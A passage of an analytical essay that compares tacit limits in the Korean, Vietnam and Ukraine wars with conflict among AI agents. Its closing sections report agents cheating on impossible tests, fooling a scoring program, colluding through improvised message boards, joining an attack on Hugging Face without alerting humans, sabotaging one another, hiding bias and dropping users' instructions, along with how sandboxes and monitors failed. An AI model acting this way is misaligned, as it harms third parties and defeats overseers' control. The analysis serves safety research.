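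Stalin's motives may have been different. His treaty of February 1950 obliged him to help China if it was at war with the United States. Slantchev argues that he tried to prevent a formal war between them so that nobody could invoke the treaty. Open Soviet participation would have made such a war harder to avoid. The rules on where Soviet pilots could fly may also have limited the fighting as much as the secrecy did, since they kept Soviet aircraft away from American ships and troops.

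Secrecy probably helped both to widen the war and to contain it. The Soviet Union could join more easily because Stalin could send pilots without announcing that he had entered the war. Secrecy then made it easier for the United States not to respond. The arrangement depended on both governments controlling what the public learned for almost three years.

### Did the two sides strike a bargain?

Perhaps each side did as much as its forces and other priorities allowed. Bellamy (2012), in *Sanctuary in the Korean War*, explains the ban on attacks north of the Yalu by American priorities in Europe. The United States wanted to save South Korea without starting a war with the Soviet Union in Western Europe, where it had more to lose, and bombing Manchuria might have started one. The American armed forces were also short of almost everything. Truman's advisers thought, according to Lineer, that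 rebuilding them would take at least two years, and the Joint Chiefs did not want to commit scarce forces to Korea. China had no navy that could have threatened Japan.

A shortage of bombers explains why the United States wanted some limit, but not why the limit ran down the middle of a river, which Schelling's theory explains much better. An air force with few bombers would want to use them on the best targets, and some of those were in Manchuria, where Truman believed enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip. Instead, American pilots spent weeks attacking the Korean ends of well-defended bridges.

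Fear of a war in Europe is also compatible with a tacit bargain. If the United States spared Manchuria because it expected Soviet retaliation, it was adjusting to the other side's likely response, as Schelling would expect. The objection would be stronger if Washington would have held back whatever the enemy did. But the orders of April 1951 allowed Ridgway to strike outside Korea if a major attack came from outside the peninsula, which suggests that American restraint depended on the enemy's conduct.

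There is much less evidence of a bargain on the communist side. In October 1950 Stalin seemed willing to let North Korea fall and accept the Americans as neighbours, saying that the Soviet Union was not ready to fight them. He might therefore have left Japan and the shipping alone even if American bombers had crossed the Yalu.

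## Unspoken limits in Vietnam and Ukraine

The Korean War had shown American and Chinese leaders how easily they could end up fighting each other. In 1965 they faced a similar risk in Vietnam, where the 17th parallel separated the communist North from the South much as the 38th had in Korea. That spring the United States began bombing the North regularly and sent its first combat units to defend the South. If those units had crossed the parallel, China might have sent troops to fight them, as it had in Korea. They stayed south of it, and American and Chinese troops never fought each other on the ground.

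### China's messages in 1965

In 1950 China had sent its clearest warning through an Indian ambassador whom the Americans distrusted. In 1965 Zhou Enlai chose Ayub Khan, the president of Pakistan, who was due to visit Washington. The University of Maryland's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and the President of Pakistan* (1965) shows that on 2 April Zhou gave him three points to pass on: China would not provoke a war, it would keep its word, and it was prepared. As proof that China kept its word, Zhou cited the warning that the United States had ignored in Korea. He also said that if the Americans bombed China on a full scale, the war would have "no boundaries".

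Johnson postponed Ayub's visit two weeks later, so China needed another messenger. On 31 May the foreign minister, Chen Yi, repeated the message to the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing. William Bundy's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Bundy)* reported that the message had not come through clearly from Ayub. Bundy had told the British they could let Chen Yi know that Washington had received it. *Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen, 2005) treats these contacts as signalling between Beijing and Washington.

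The United States also sent messages to China. Zhou told Ayub that American diplomats had said in talks with the Chinese in Warsaw that the United States did not intend to fight China, but he also complained of an American threat that a second Korea would spread to China. Moscow also used an intermediary to warn Washington. According to notes to another document from the University of Maryland, the Soviet ambassador in Paris was to tell President de Gaulle that the Soviet Union would support North Vietnam.

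China was clearest about an attack on its own territory and much vaguer about an attack on North Vietnam. On 16 May Zhou told two representatives of the southern communists about his message. Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965) quotes him as saying that China would go to Vietnam if Vietnam was "in need, as we did in Korea". He did not say whether a landing on the coast would count as need or whether only a march on Hanoi would.

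Bundy thought Chen was saying that China would stay out unless it was itself attacked. On that reading, the United States could have invaded North Vietnam without fighting China, so the message cannot fully explain why the Americans did not invade. American leaders also remembered Korea and could see what China was doing.

### Chinese and Soviet personnel in the North

Acheson had dismissed China's warning in 1950 because China risked nothing by giving it, but in 1965 China took a considerable risk by sending troops to North Vietnam. Shao and Zhang's *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75* reports that the deployment began in June. About 320,000 troops served there by 1969, with at most 170,000 present at once. According to HistoryNet, the total comprised 150,000 anti-aircraft troops and 170,000 engineers. They repaired roads and railways, fired at American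 aircraft, and freed North Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the South. More than a thousand of the Chinese troops died.

An American army approaching Hanoi would probably have run into these men. China also reinforced its provinces near Vietnam because, according to Shao and Zhang, it had placed too few troops near the border at the start of the Korean War. But China kept its forces out of South Vietnam and never sent the volunteer pilots that Hanoi asked for in April.

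The Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam with radar, guns and anti-aircraft missiles. In April 1965 it agreed to let Soviet citizens fight in Vietnam, according to Shao and Zhang. Soviet crews operated the first missile batteries while they trained Vietnamese replacements, and in July one battery shot down an American F-4. By Russian counts, nearly 11,000 Soviet military personnel served in Vietnam during the war. As in Korea, Moscow did not admit that its men were firing at Americans, and Washington did not press the matter.

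### Where American forces could go

The United States had more than 500,000 troops in South Vietnam by 1968, but never invaded the North. It also limited its bombing by setting up sanctuaries around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong and along the Chinese border, to avoid bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts*. In 1965 aircraft could not attack within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the centre of Hanoi or 10 (19 km) of Haiphong, according to Perlego's *Operation Rolling Thunder*. The border zone was 25 to 30 nautical miles deep. Fear of China also kept the heavy B-52 bombers to a very limited role over the North for much of the war, according to the Department of Defense's *To Hanoi and Back*.

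These distances did not last. Drake notes in *Rules of Defeat* that American fighters could not attack military targets in Hanoi and Haiphong for over a year, but from mid-1966 Johnson approved more and more targets near both cities. In August 1967 he allowed strikes on railway targets inside the border zone. That month Chinese fighters shot down two American aircraft that had strayed into China, and neither government took the matter further.

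The CIA's *Possible Alternatives to the Rolling Thunder Program* (1968) considered protecting only a radius of 3 nautical miles around Hanoi and 1.5 around Haiphong from bombing. Hanoi's protected area would then have been one hundredth of its size in 1965. In 1972 Nixon mined Haiphong's harbour and sent B-52s against Hanoi. The limits at the Chinese frontier and on invading the North, which marked differences in kind, held throughout. The limits defined by distance gave way, as the five-mile rule on the Yalu had.

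### Would China have fought?

*Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that China and the United States tacitly agreed to limit their involvement because both feared a wider war. The historian Qiang Zhai gives a similar account in *China Contributed Substantially to Vietnam War Victory, Claims Scholar*, an interview with DiIorio. He says Hanoi and Beijing secretly agreed that China would send ground troops if the Americans invaded the North. He thinks Johnson remembered Korea and was right to be careful, and that critics who called China's threat a bluff were wrong.

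The research that HistoryNet describes suggests that China had a more graded plan. If the Americans invaded only the southern part of North Vietnam, China would send more aid and let the North Vietnamese fight. If the Americans reached the northern part or bombed southern China, it would send combat units. If so, China's vagueness protected more territory than China was ready to fight for. Schelling's theory favours clear lines because both sides can recognize them, but with a clear line the Americans would also have known how far they could safely go.

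A vague warning can deter if the possible loss is large. Suppose invading North Vietnam was worth 2 to the United States if China stayed out, and a war with China would leave it 8 worse off than not invading. The United States would then expect to gain from invading only if it thought the chance of Chinese entry was below 20 percent. After the Korean War, few American officials could be that confident that China would stay out.

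HistoryNet also presents the opposite view, that the United States missed an opportunity. North Vietnam's defence minister, Vo Nguyen Giap, told his subordinates not to provoke the Americans into even a limited invasion, and expected to fight alone if one came. His fear shows that a threat to invade might have tied down North Vietnamese troops. It is weaker evidence of what China would have done, because Mao could have acted for his own security whatever Giap preferred. The Americans also had less reason to invade the North than they had in Korea in 1950. They wanted to preserve South Vietnam, whereas after Inchon they had hoped to unify Korea.

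The Korean War therefore probably helped to keep the United States out of North Vietnam. The American and Chinese governments both referred to it, China backed its words with troops, and Washington took care to reassure Beijing. But the two countries had already fought each other in Korea, over a very similar line. Powers without such a history may find a vague warning much harder to interpret.

### Rosen's criticism of limited war

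In *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, the American political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen (1982) argues that Schelling and Robert Osgood, another theorist of limited war, left the fighting out of their theories. They treated limited war as bargaining, in which each side uses military action to show the enemy how determined it is. Rosen finds that American officials discussed how to defeat guerrillas in 1961 and 1962, but by 1964 were asking what message an action would send.

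In November 1964 a working group told Johnson that he could carry on as before, bomb the North heavily at once, or increase the pressure gradually while offering to negotiate. His policy came closest to the gradual option, although the group admitted that that option's measures would almost certainly not destroy the North's ability to support the insurgency. The following spring an official tried to replace the first Marines with an airborne brigade, apparently because the Marines' heavier equipment would suggest that they had come to stay. Meanwhile Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, asked what strategy the troops were supposed to follow and got no answer.

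Rosen thinks signalling let Johnson put off decisions about how to win and how many troops to commit. It also led officials to choose a slow war they expected Americans to dislike. He quotes a general's complaint that a senior official had refused to let aircraft attack unfinished missile sites, on the theory that the North would not use them. Rosen warns that the story seems secondhand, but North Vietnam did concentrate missiles inside the Hanoi and Haiphong sanctuaries, so the restrictions put American forces at a military disadvantage.

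Rosen's criticism applies better to the messages for Hanoi than to those for Beijing. The United States wanted Hanoi to give up a goal it had fought for since the 1940s, and gradual bombing failed to persuade it. Washington asked much less of Beijing, which only had to keep its army out of the ground war. Johnson said that if China threatened to retaliate, "we'd have plenty of time to ease off the bombing." Slow escalation may therefore have helped avoid a war with China while being a poor way to win the one in Vietnam. Rosen accepts that the need to avoid nuclear war was "unquestionable", and he doubts that the heavier bombing the generals wanted would have won the war.

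### The war spreads to Cambodia

Cambodia was neutral but too weak to keep the belligerents out. North Vietnamese troops had bases along its eastern border, and by the late 1960s they were receiving supplies through its main port. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, had asked for an international conference to guarantee its borders and neutrality. According to Bundy's memorandum, Britain pressed the Soviet Union about such a conference on 2 June 1965 and got no response. Sihanouk had just written to the *New York Times* that China would swallow him if it gained power in the region.

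On 18 March 1969 the United States began bombing the bases in secret. Over the next fourteen months, B-52s dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on Cambodia, while false records placed the targets in South Vietnam. In April 1969 Washington formally declared that it respected Cambodia's neutrality and borders. Hanoi could hardly protest, because it denied having troops there. Sihanouk had hinted to an American envoy in 1968 that he would not object to the pursuit of communist troops in uninhabited areas, but historians disagree about whether he accepted bombing on this scale.

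The secrecy about the attacks on Cambodia resembles the secrecy about the air war in Korea, but its result was worse. In Korea, secrecy helped two strong powers avoid fighting each other, whereas in Cambodia it hid attacks on a country that could not retaliate, so the attackers had less need to stop.

General Lon Nol and his allies overthrew Sihanouk in March 1970 and demanded that North Vietnamese troops leave. The troops instead moved deeper into the country and fought Lon Nol's army. At the end of April, American and South Vietnamese forces invaded to destroy the border bases. Nixon told the American forces to go no more than 30 km into Cambodia and to be out by 30 June. They kept to both limits, but American bombing went on until Congress stopped it in August 1973. Estimates of how many Cambodians the bombing killed range from tens of thousands to about 150,000. The Khmer Rouge won the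 civil war in 1975 and went on to kill well over a million people.

The Cambodian border was at least as easy to recognize as the 17th parallel. It failed as a limit because no strong power was willing to punish those who crossed it. China sheltered Sihanouk and increased its aid to Hanoi, but did not threaten to fight for Cambodia. Shao and Zhang show that China feared a Soviet attack more than an American one after the Sino-Soviet border clashes of March 1969, and it had withdrawn its troops from North Vietnam by July 1970.

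The limits the strong powers observed with each other may have made things worse for Cambodia. American soldiers could not invade North Vietnam, so they had more reason to attack its bases and supply routes elsewhere. Laos, whose neutrality fourteen governments had declared in 1962, suffered for the same reason. But the bases would have been tempting targets even without the ban. The United States also left them largely alone for several years while the ban was in force, so it cannot fully explain the later attacks.

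### Outside involvement in Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NATO governments had to decide how much they could help without joining the war. In March President Biden said American forces would not fight Russia in Ukraine but would defend every inch of NATO territory. The allies sent weapons, money and intelligence but refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which might have required them to shoot down Russian aircraft.

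Russia has not launched an acknowledged attack on the bases and airports inside NATO that supply Ukraine, the most important of which is near Rzeszów in south-eastern Poland. On 12 March 2022 a Russian deputy foreign minister called Western arms convoys legitimate targets. The next day Russian missiles killed dozens of people at a Ukrainian training base about 25 km from the Polish border. Supplies kept moving through Poland, much as MacArthur's had passed safely through Japan and Pusan.

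NATO and Russia never agreed to exchange one restraint for the other. Each also had a strong reason of its own to hold back, because a war between them could become nuclear. As in Korea, it is hard to tell a tacit bargain from two separate decisions to be careful.

Both restraints have had exceptions. Leaked American documents from early 2023 listed nearly a hundred special forces personnel from NATO countries as being in Ukraine. In December 2025 a British soldier died there in an accident away from the front while watching Ukrainian forces test equipment. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, where allied aircraft shot some of them down. Two months later an explosion damaged a Polish railway used to supply Ukraine. Poland blamed Russian intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

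Governments have sometimes helped each other play down incidents. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction, but the BBC later reported that the pilot had believed he had permission to fire. That November, a missile killed two people in a Polish village. NATO allies waited for evidence before responding, and within a day concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile.

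The limits on what Ukraine received, and where it could use it, were much less stable.

| Restriction | While it held | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fighter aircraft | Washington turned down a Polish plan to transfer MiG-29s in March 2022 | Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s in spring 2023, and the first F-16s arrived in summer 2024 |
| No Western battle tanks | The allies sent only Soviet-designed tanks in 2022 | Britain, Germany and the United States promised their own in January 2023 |
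| No long-range American missiles | The rockets supplied in 2022 reached about 80 km | Ukraine received missiles with a range of about 165 km in October 2023 and 300 km in spring 2024 |
| No American weapons fired into Russia | Ukraine promised in 2022 not to do so | Biden allowed strikes near Kharkiv in May 2024, and with the 300 km missiles that November |

North Korea also joined the war on Russia's side, sending more than 10,000 soldiers from autumn 2024. They fought mainly in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had occupied that August. NATO sent no combat units in reply, but American officials said the North Koreans' arrival was part of the reason Biden decided in November to relax a limit on US involvement.

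Some restraint on weapons continued after Biden left office. In October 2025 Trump declined to supply Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly more than 1,500 km. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops to Ukraine, but only after a ceasefire. The Kyiv Independent reported that in late 2026 American envoys were still ruling out American troops and bases in Ukraine, even after the war.

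### Were the lines ever firm?

In September 2024 Putin said that allowing Ukraine to fire long-range Western missiles into Russia would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia. When Biden and the British government allowed such strikes two months later, Russia loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia warned the United States shortly before the launch and did not attack any NATO country. In January 2026 it fired another Oreshnik at the Lviv region, which borders Poland.

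Zelensky and many supporters of Ukraine argue that such lines were never firm, that the allies frightened themselves, and that Ukraine lost people and territory while it waited. The Kursk operation supports their view, because Ukraine seized Russian land with the help of Western equipment and Russia did not use nuclear weapons or attack NATO. Delay also gave Russia time to adapt. American officials said that by the summer of 2024 it had moved most of the aircraft Ukraine wanted to hit out of the missiles' range. Rosen had made a similar complaint about the missile sites around Hanoi.

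The opposite view is that Russia accepted each step because it was small and came slowly. Moscow had time to prepare its public and its forces, and never faced a sudden change that seemed to demand a dramatic response. The allies could watch how Russia reacted and stop if its reactions became more dangerous. American officials took the nuclear risk seriously in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating and Putin said his threats were "not a bluff". If this is right, sending everything in the first months would have been riskier than sending it over three years.

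The lack of a Russian attack is weaker evidence of bluffing than it may seem. Suppose it was equally likely at the outset that Russia was bluffing completely or that each of six steps carried a 10 percent chance of an attack on NATO. In the second case, all six steps would still pass without an attack 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). After six quiet steps, the chance that the risk was real would still be about 35 percent. If the supposed risk were 50 percent per step, that chance would be below 2 percent. The record therefore makes it very unlikely that Russia was poised to attack at the first crossing, but it does not rule out a smaller danger.

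It also does not show what would have happened if the allies had moved faster. The limits on weapons were probably soft, because Russia never found a penalty for crossing them that it was willing to inflict on NATO. The allies discovered this by testing the limits slowly, which kept each risk fairly small. They gained most of the safety from this caution, while Ukraine suffered most of the harm.

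## Staying out and keeping apart among AI agents

NATO governments could wait months between steps in Ukraine to see how Russia reacted. AI agents can act in seconds, so a fight between two of them might draw in others before any person has looked at it. Whether neutrality or a buffer could prevent that depends first on who would stay out of which fights.

The belligerents are agents that try to stop each other or damage each other's work. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts an Anthropic experiment in which agents with conflicting goals did this. The outsiders are agents that could join in but have not, and companies whose computers the fight might pass through. Each agent has a principal, who may not have ordered the fight or even know about it. In that respect an agent is closer to a privateer than to a state. Its principal can be neutral while it fights,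 much as Britain was neutral while the *Alabama* destroyed American ships.

Words such as "join" and "decide" describe what agents do here, without implying that agents understand or intend anything as people do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses such words in the same way.

Agents differ from states in ways that affect any attempt to keep a conflict from spreading. They exchange information very quickly, whereas most of the states that joined wars in Shirkey's data had at least a month to think about it. Many agents are also copies of one model. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), adds that one coordinator can deal directly with every member of a large group.

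Copying also makes punishment less effective. A state that joins the losing side may lose territory, but if someone shuts down an agent, its copies keep running. A penalty will usually have to fall on the principal to deter anyone. Agents also have no territory, only accounts and permission to use machines. Those machines often belong to somebody else and serve many other customers, so there may be no frontier that everyone recognizes.

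A principal that notices a fight in time can shut down its agents far more easily than a government can recall an army, which helps to keep fights small. But it can't shut down agents that belong to other principals.

### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

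OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the permitted method. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks improvised a message board on an internal service that the agents shared. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these exchanges on 11 July, and about 700 of these agents took part.

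Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it, and they did so quickly. One agent called the attack malicious and kept away. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human about the misconduct, but none that actually alerted one.

The agents did sometimes restrain one another. An agent might announce a risky step in advance and wait for objections. One asked whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea when another replied that this would be manipulating a person. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to its plan before going ahead, whereas the League of Neutrals had asked for eight days' notice.

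Most agents had a practical reason to join the attack. METR used an AI system to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. According to the classifications, 97 hoped to learn about the program that scored the test, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

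The example of others still seems to have mattered. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites an agent that gave "peers doing it" in its reasoning as a reason to continue. He adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been inclined to do so anyway. METR's account supports this second point, because the agents that found the board were usually trying to get round impossible tasks.

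Yamamoto and Bremer's finding that great powers follow one another into wars has a similar weakness. The problem is greater with the AI agents, because about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a single model, with the same training and similar tasks. They may have joined because they shared an inclination to attack, not because they were following others. Testing this would require giving the same opportunity to agents that knew of no peers. The investigators could not run that test on the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. Anderson also notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Agents in ordinary use might join less readily.

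The case shows that agents can join an attack within hours, but it was not a war between two sides. METR describes no agents fighting for Hugging Face, so none had to choose a side or consider how a rival would respond.

For the same reason, the entry game fits this case badly. In that game, an outsider enters because it expects to lose if a rival shapes the outcome alone, but these agents shared what they found. An agent interested only in its own score could have let the others do the work and then read the results. METR noticed no such free-riding, and some agents ended their own runs to give the others information. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to other agents.

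### Neutral agents and neutral hosts

By analogy with the Hague rules, a neutral agent would take no part in a fight and would give neither side passwords, tools or computing power. Its principal could instruct it to do so. But the July agents were also instructed to use only one method against one target. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds but carried on, so an instruction to stay out is weak evidence that an agent will obey it.

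A company that hosts agents is a better candidate for a duty of neutrality, because it controls the machines and can close an account. Hosts already do this. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, it also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had been working from a computing environment that one of Modal's customers rented. Modal was roughly like a neutral country that one belligerent was using as a base. Laws and contracts may already oblige hosts to act in such cases. A duty of neutrality would also require them to treat both sides alike, even if one was a better customer.

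The standard of care for hosts would be hard to set. Britain had been warned about the *Alabama*, whereas a host may see that a customer's program is running without knowing what it is for. A fixed deadline, like the 24-hour limit in neutral ports, would be easier to check. For example, hosts might have to suspend an account within four hours of a signed complaint. But hundreds of agents could join an attack in that time, and a belligerent could send false complaints to get its enemy's agents suspended.

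Someone would also have to verify that a declared neutral was staying neutral. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier tied to a verified legal owner. They also propose keeping a tamper-proof log of what each agent does.

This remains mostly a proposal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' official summary of a study by Reid and colleagues, describes identity registers and reputation systems for agents in open environments as "not widely established". Without them, one agent can pose as many agents, so it could declare itself neutral under one name and fight under another.

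One of the July agents accidentally impersonated another on 13 July. At least 19 agents later published keys for signing their messages, though one apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Their records were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained false outputs the agents had produced while testing ways to fool the scoring program. The ones METR found were small and obvious, but an agent secretly breaking its neutrality would have more reason to hide the evidence. METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation and about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it began more than two weeks after the attack. A belligerent would need to know during the fighting whether a neutral was cheating.

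### Programs that can read each other

Conditional neutrality might suit software better than it suited Austria and Russia in 1870, when each had to guess what the other would do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a type of game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

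Suppose two outsiders play the entry game this way. As before, each gets 3 if both stay out and 1 if both enter, while an outsider that enters alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. One program they could submit stays out if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise enters. If both players submit this program, both stay out and each gets 3. If only one does, its program enters and the other player gets at most 1.

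Mutual restraint was already self-enforcing in this game, but an outsider would stay out only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. The matching program makes restraint much safer. Suppose the other player submits the same program with probability r, and otherwise submits one that always enters. The matching program is then worth 3r + 1(1 − r), or 1 + 2r. A program that always enters is worth only 1, because the other side enters in either case. The matching program is therefore better whenever r is above zero.

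Two matching programs still stay out in the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the game, where entering alone is worth 4 and reassurance fails. They earn 3 each, and a player that switches to another program gets at most 1.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, because the program would enter against one that always stays out, and even against a copy of itself with one extra space. Duclaux and colleagues describe a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each program's decision seems to depend on first proving what the other will do.

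Analysing another program's code has been difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's code, but methods for analysing it broke so easily that the top finishers ignored it.

Today's language-model agents do not meet the theory's assumptions. Other parties usually cannot read them, because a company may let people send questions to a model without releasing its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Even with the weights, nobody can generally prove what a large model will do in a new situation. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions, what it has read and often chance, so two copies may act differently. A principal can also change the model or its instructions after the other side has inspected them.

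An agent could instead write a short program to make the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit programs that read each other, so each side can inspect the other's program but not the model that wrote it. To use this for neutrality, someone both sides trusted would have to run the programs and stop the agents from acting against the result. So far the idea exists only in theory and experiments.

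Transparency between agents could also make fights larger, because two outsiders that trust each other to stay out can use that trust to join in together. Duclaux and colleagues model programs with only partial information about each other, and find in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that more transparency leads to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because they are concerned with collusion between agents that are supposed to check each other.

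### Sandboxes, rate limits and automatic halts

The closest counterpart of a buffer is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The July agents worked in separate sandboxes, but this did not keep them apart because every agent could use the same internal service. OpenAI had replaced that service on 6 July while dealing with a security problem, and had wiped an earlier message board without knowing it was there. Agents set up new ones within about two days.

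Separation also failed in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where, according to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate between runs.

Fazal found that buffer states are unusually likely to be conquered. A service that connects sandboxes may be a target for a similar reason, since whoever controls it can reach the agents in every sandbox it connects. By 13 July the agents had administrator access to the service that connected sandboxes at OpenAI.

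Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents are valuable mainly for what they do outside the sandbox, so sealing it completely would defeat much of its purpose. They propose a network in which agents reach the outside through monitored gateways and people check actions with real consequences. Further barriers would divide the network into compartments, so that an agent that runs code, for example, could not directly call one that holds data. They acknowledge that any gateway might let something dangerous through, and that a capable system could overwhelm the people checking its actions. They are writing about a future network, and only some of the measures they discuss are in use today.

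| Measure | Nearest counterpart between states | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate sandbox for each agent | Buffer state | In use, but failed at OpenAI in July |
| Monitored gateways between groups of agents | Guarded frontier crossing | Proposed for a future network |
| Limits on how fast an agent can act | Width of a buffer | In use on single services, proposed as an automatic response to suspicious groups |
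| Shutting down one's own agents | Recalling troops | In use |
| Halting all agents in a shared network | Ceasefire imposed from outside | Proposed |

A rate limit gives defenders time, as a buffer does when an army has to march across it. Suppose each agent in an attack recruits another every ten minutes, and a person needs two hours to notice and respond. By then, one agent would have become 4,096. If a limit on messages slowed recruitment to once an hour, there would be only four. Companies already set such limits for ordinary reasons. OpenAI limited how fast METR's investigators could use its models, and raised the limit tenfold during their work. But an attacker with many accounts can get around per-account limits, so this measure too depends on knowing who owns which agent.

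Tomašev and colleagues want automatic responses to strengthen as the danger grows, from higher costs and rate limits for particular agents up to a pause of all non-essential activity. The pause would last until someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. If an agent has passed part of its work to others, whoever stops it would also have to find and stop those tasks.

The July attack provides some evidence that stopping agents works. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring program, so some agents might have abandoned it anyway.

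A halt would be harder to use in a fight between two sides. If only one side's agents stop, the other side gains, so neither principal will want to halt its agents first. A halt for everyone would also stop agents defending against an attack, and an attacker might trigger it for that reason. Exempting the defenders would mean deciding which agents were defending, which is also the main difficulty with qualified neutrality.

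Someone would also need the authority to halt both sides. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. If one organization runs all the agents, it can stop them, and OpenAI was in this position in July. Several organizations can also agree on rules for a shared environment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests that such rules could include automatic halts when monitoring finds signs of collusion, such as prices that move together.

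Open environments have no central authority. An organization can restrict its own agent tightly, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. Either choice might keep its agent out of a fight, but neither would stop two other agents from fighting on machines that all three use.

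## Whether AI agents keep conflicts within limits

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment that Anderson recounts, in which three agents fought over a shared server. The agents were copies of one model. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program on the server, but in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could replace the original, so their goals were incompatible. Anthropic let the agents run for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

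All the models soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return. They stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised their own software to protect it. Some fights ended when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. Others were still unsettled after four hours.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

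The 98 percent figure covers how the fights ended, but not how far they went first. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents reversed the result and agreed on a truce. Anthropic points out that a model better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. If another company's work had been running on that server, the fight could have seriously damaged it before the truce.

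In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute by comparing how well the program performed in each language, and the losers gave up their claim to the program. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and it wrote in its reasoning that it should not be seen to do so. The *Alabama* claims, by contrast, went to a tribunal with a neutral majority. By conceding, the losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions. A user who learned of this might reject the result and send the agent back to finish the job.

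The truces are encouraging, but they come from one kind of task, in a test that Anthropic ran on its own models. The agents in each run were also copies, which may have helped them understand each other. Being alike does not always help, though. When Anthropic let agents communicate while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all arrived at the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment.

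### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

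The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model has 14 results, counting both sides of its game against a copy of itself, so one result is about 7 percent.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signals, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
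| All-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike, so a model that made the threat without firing anything would apparently count in both rows.

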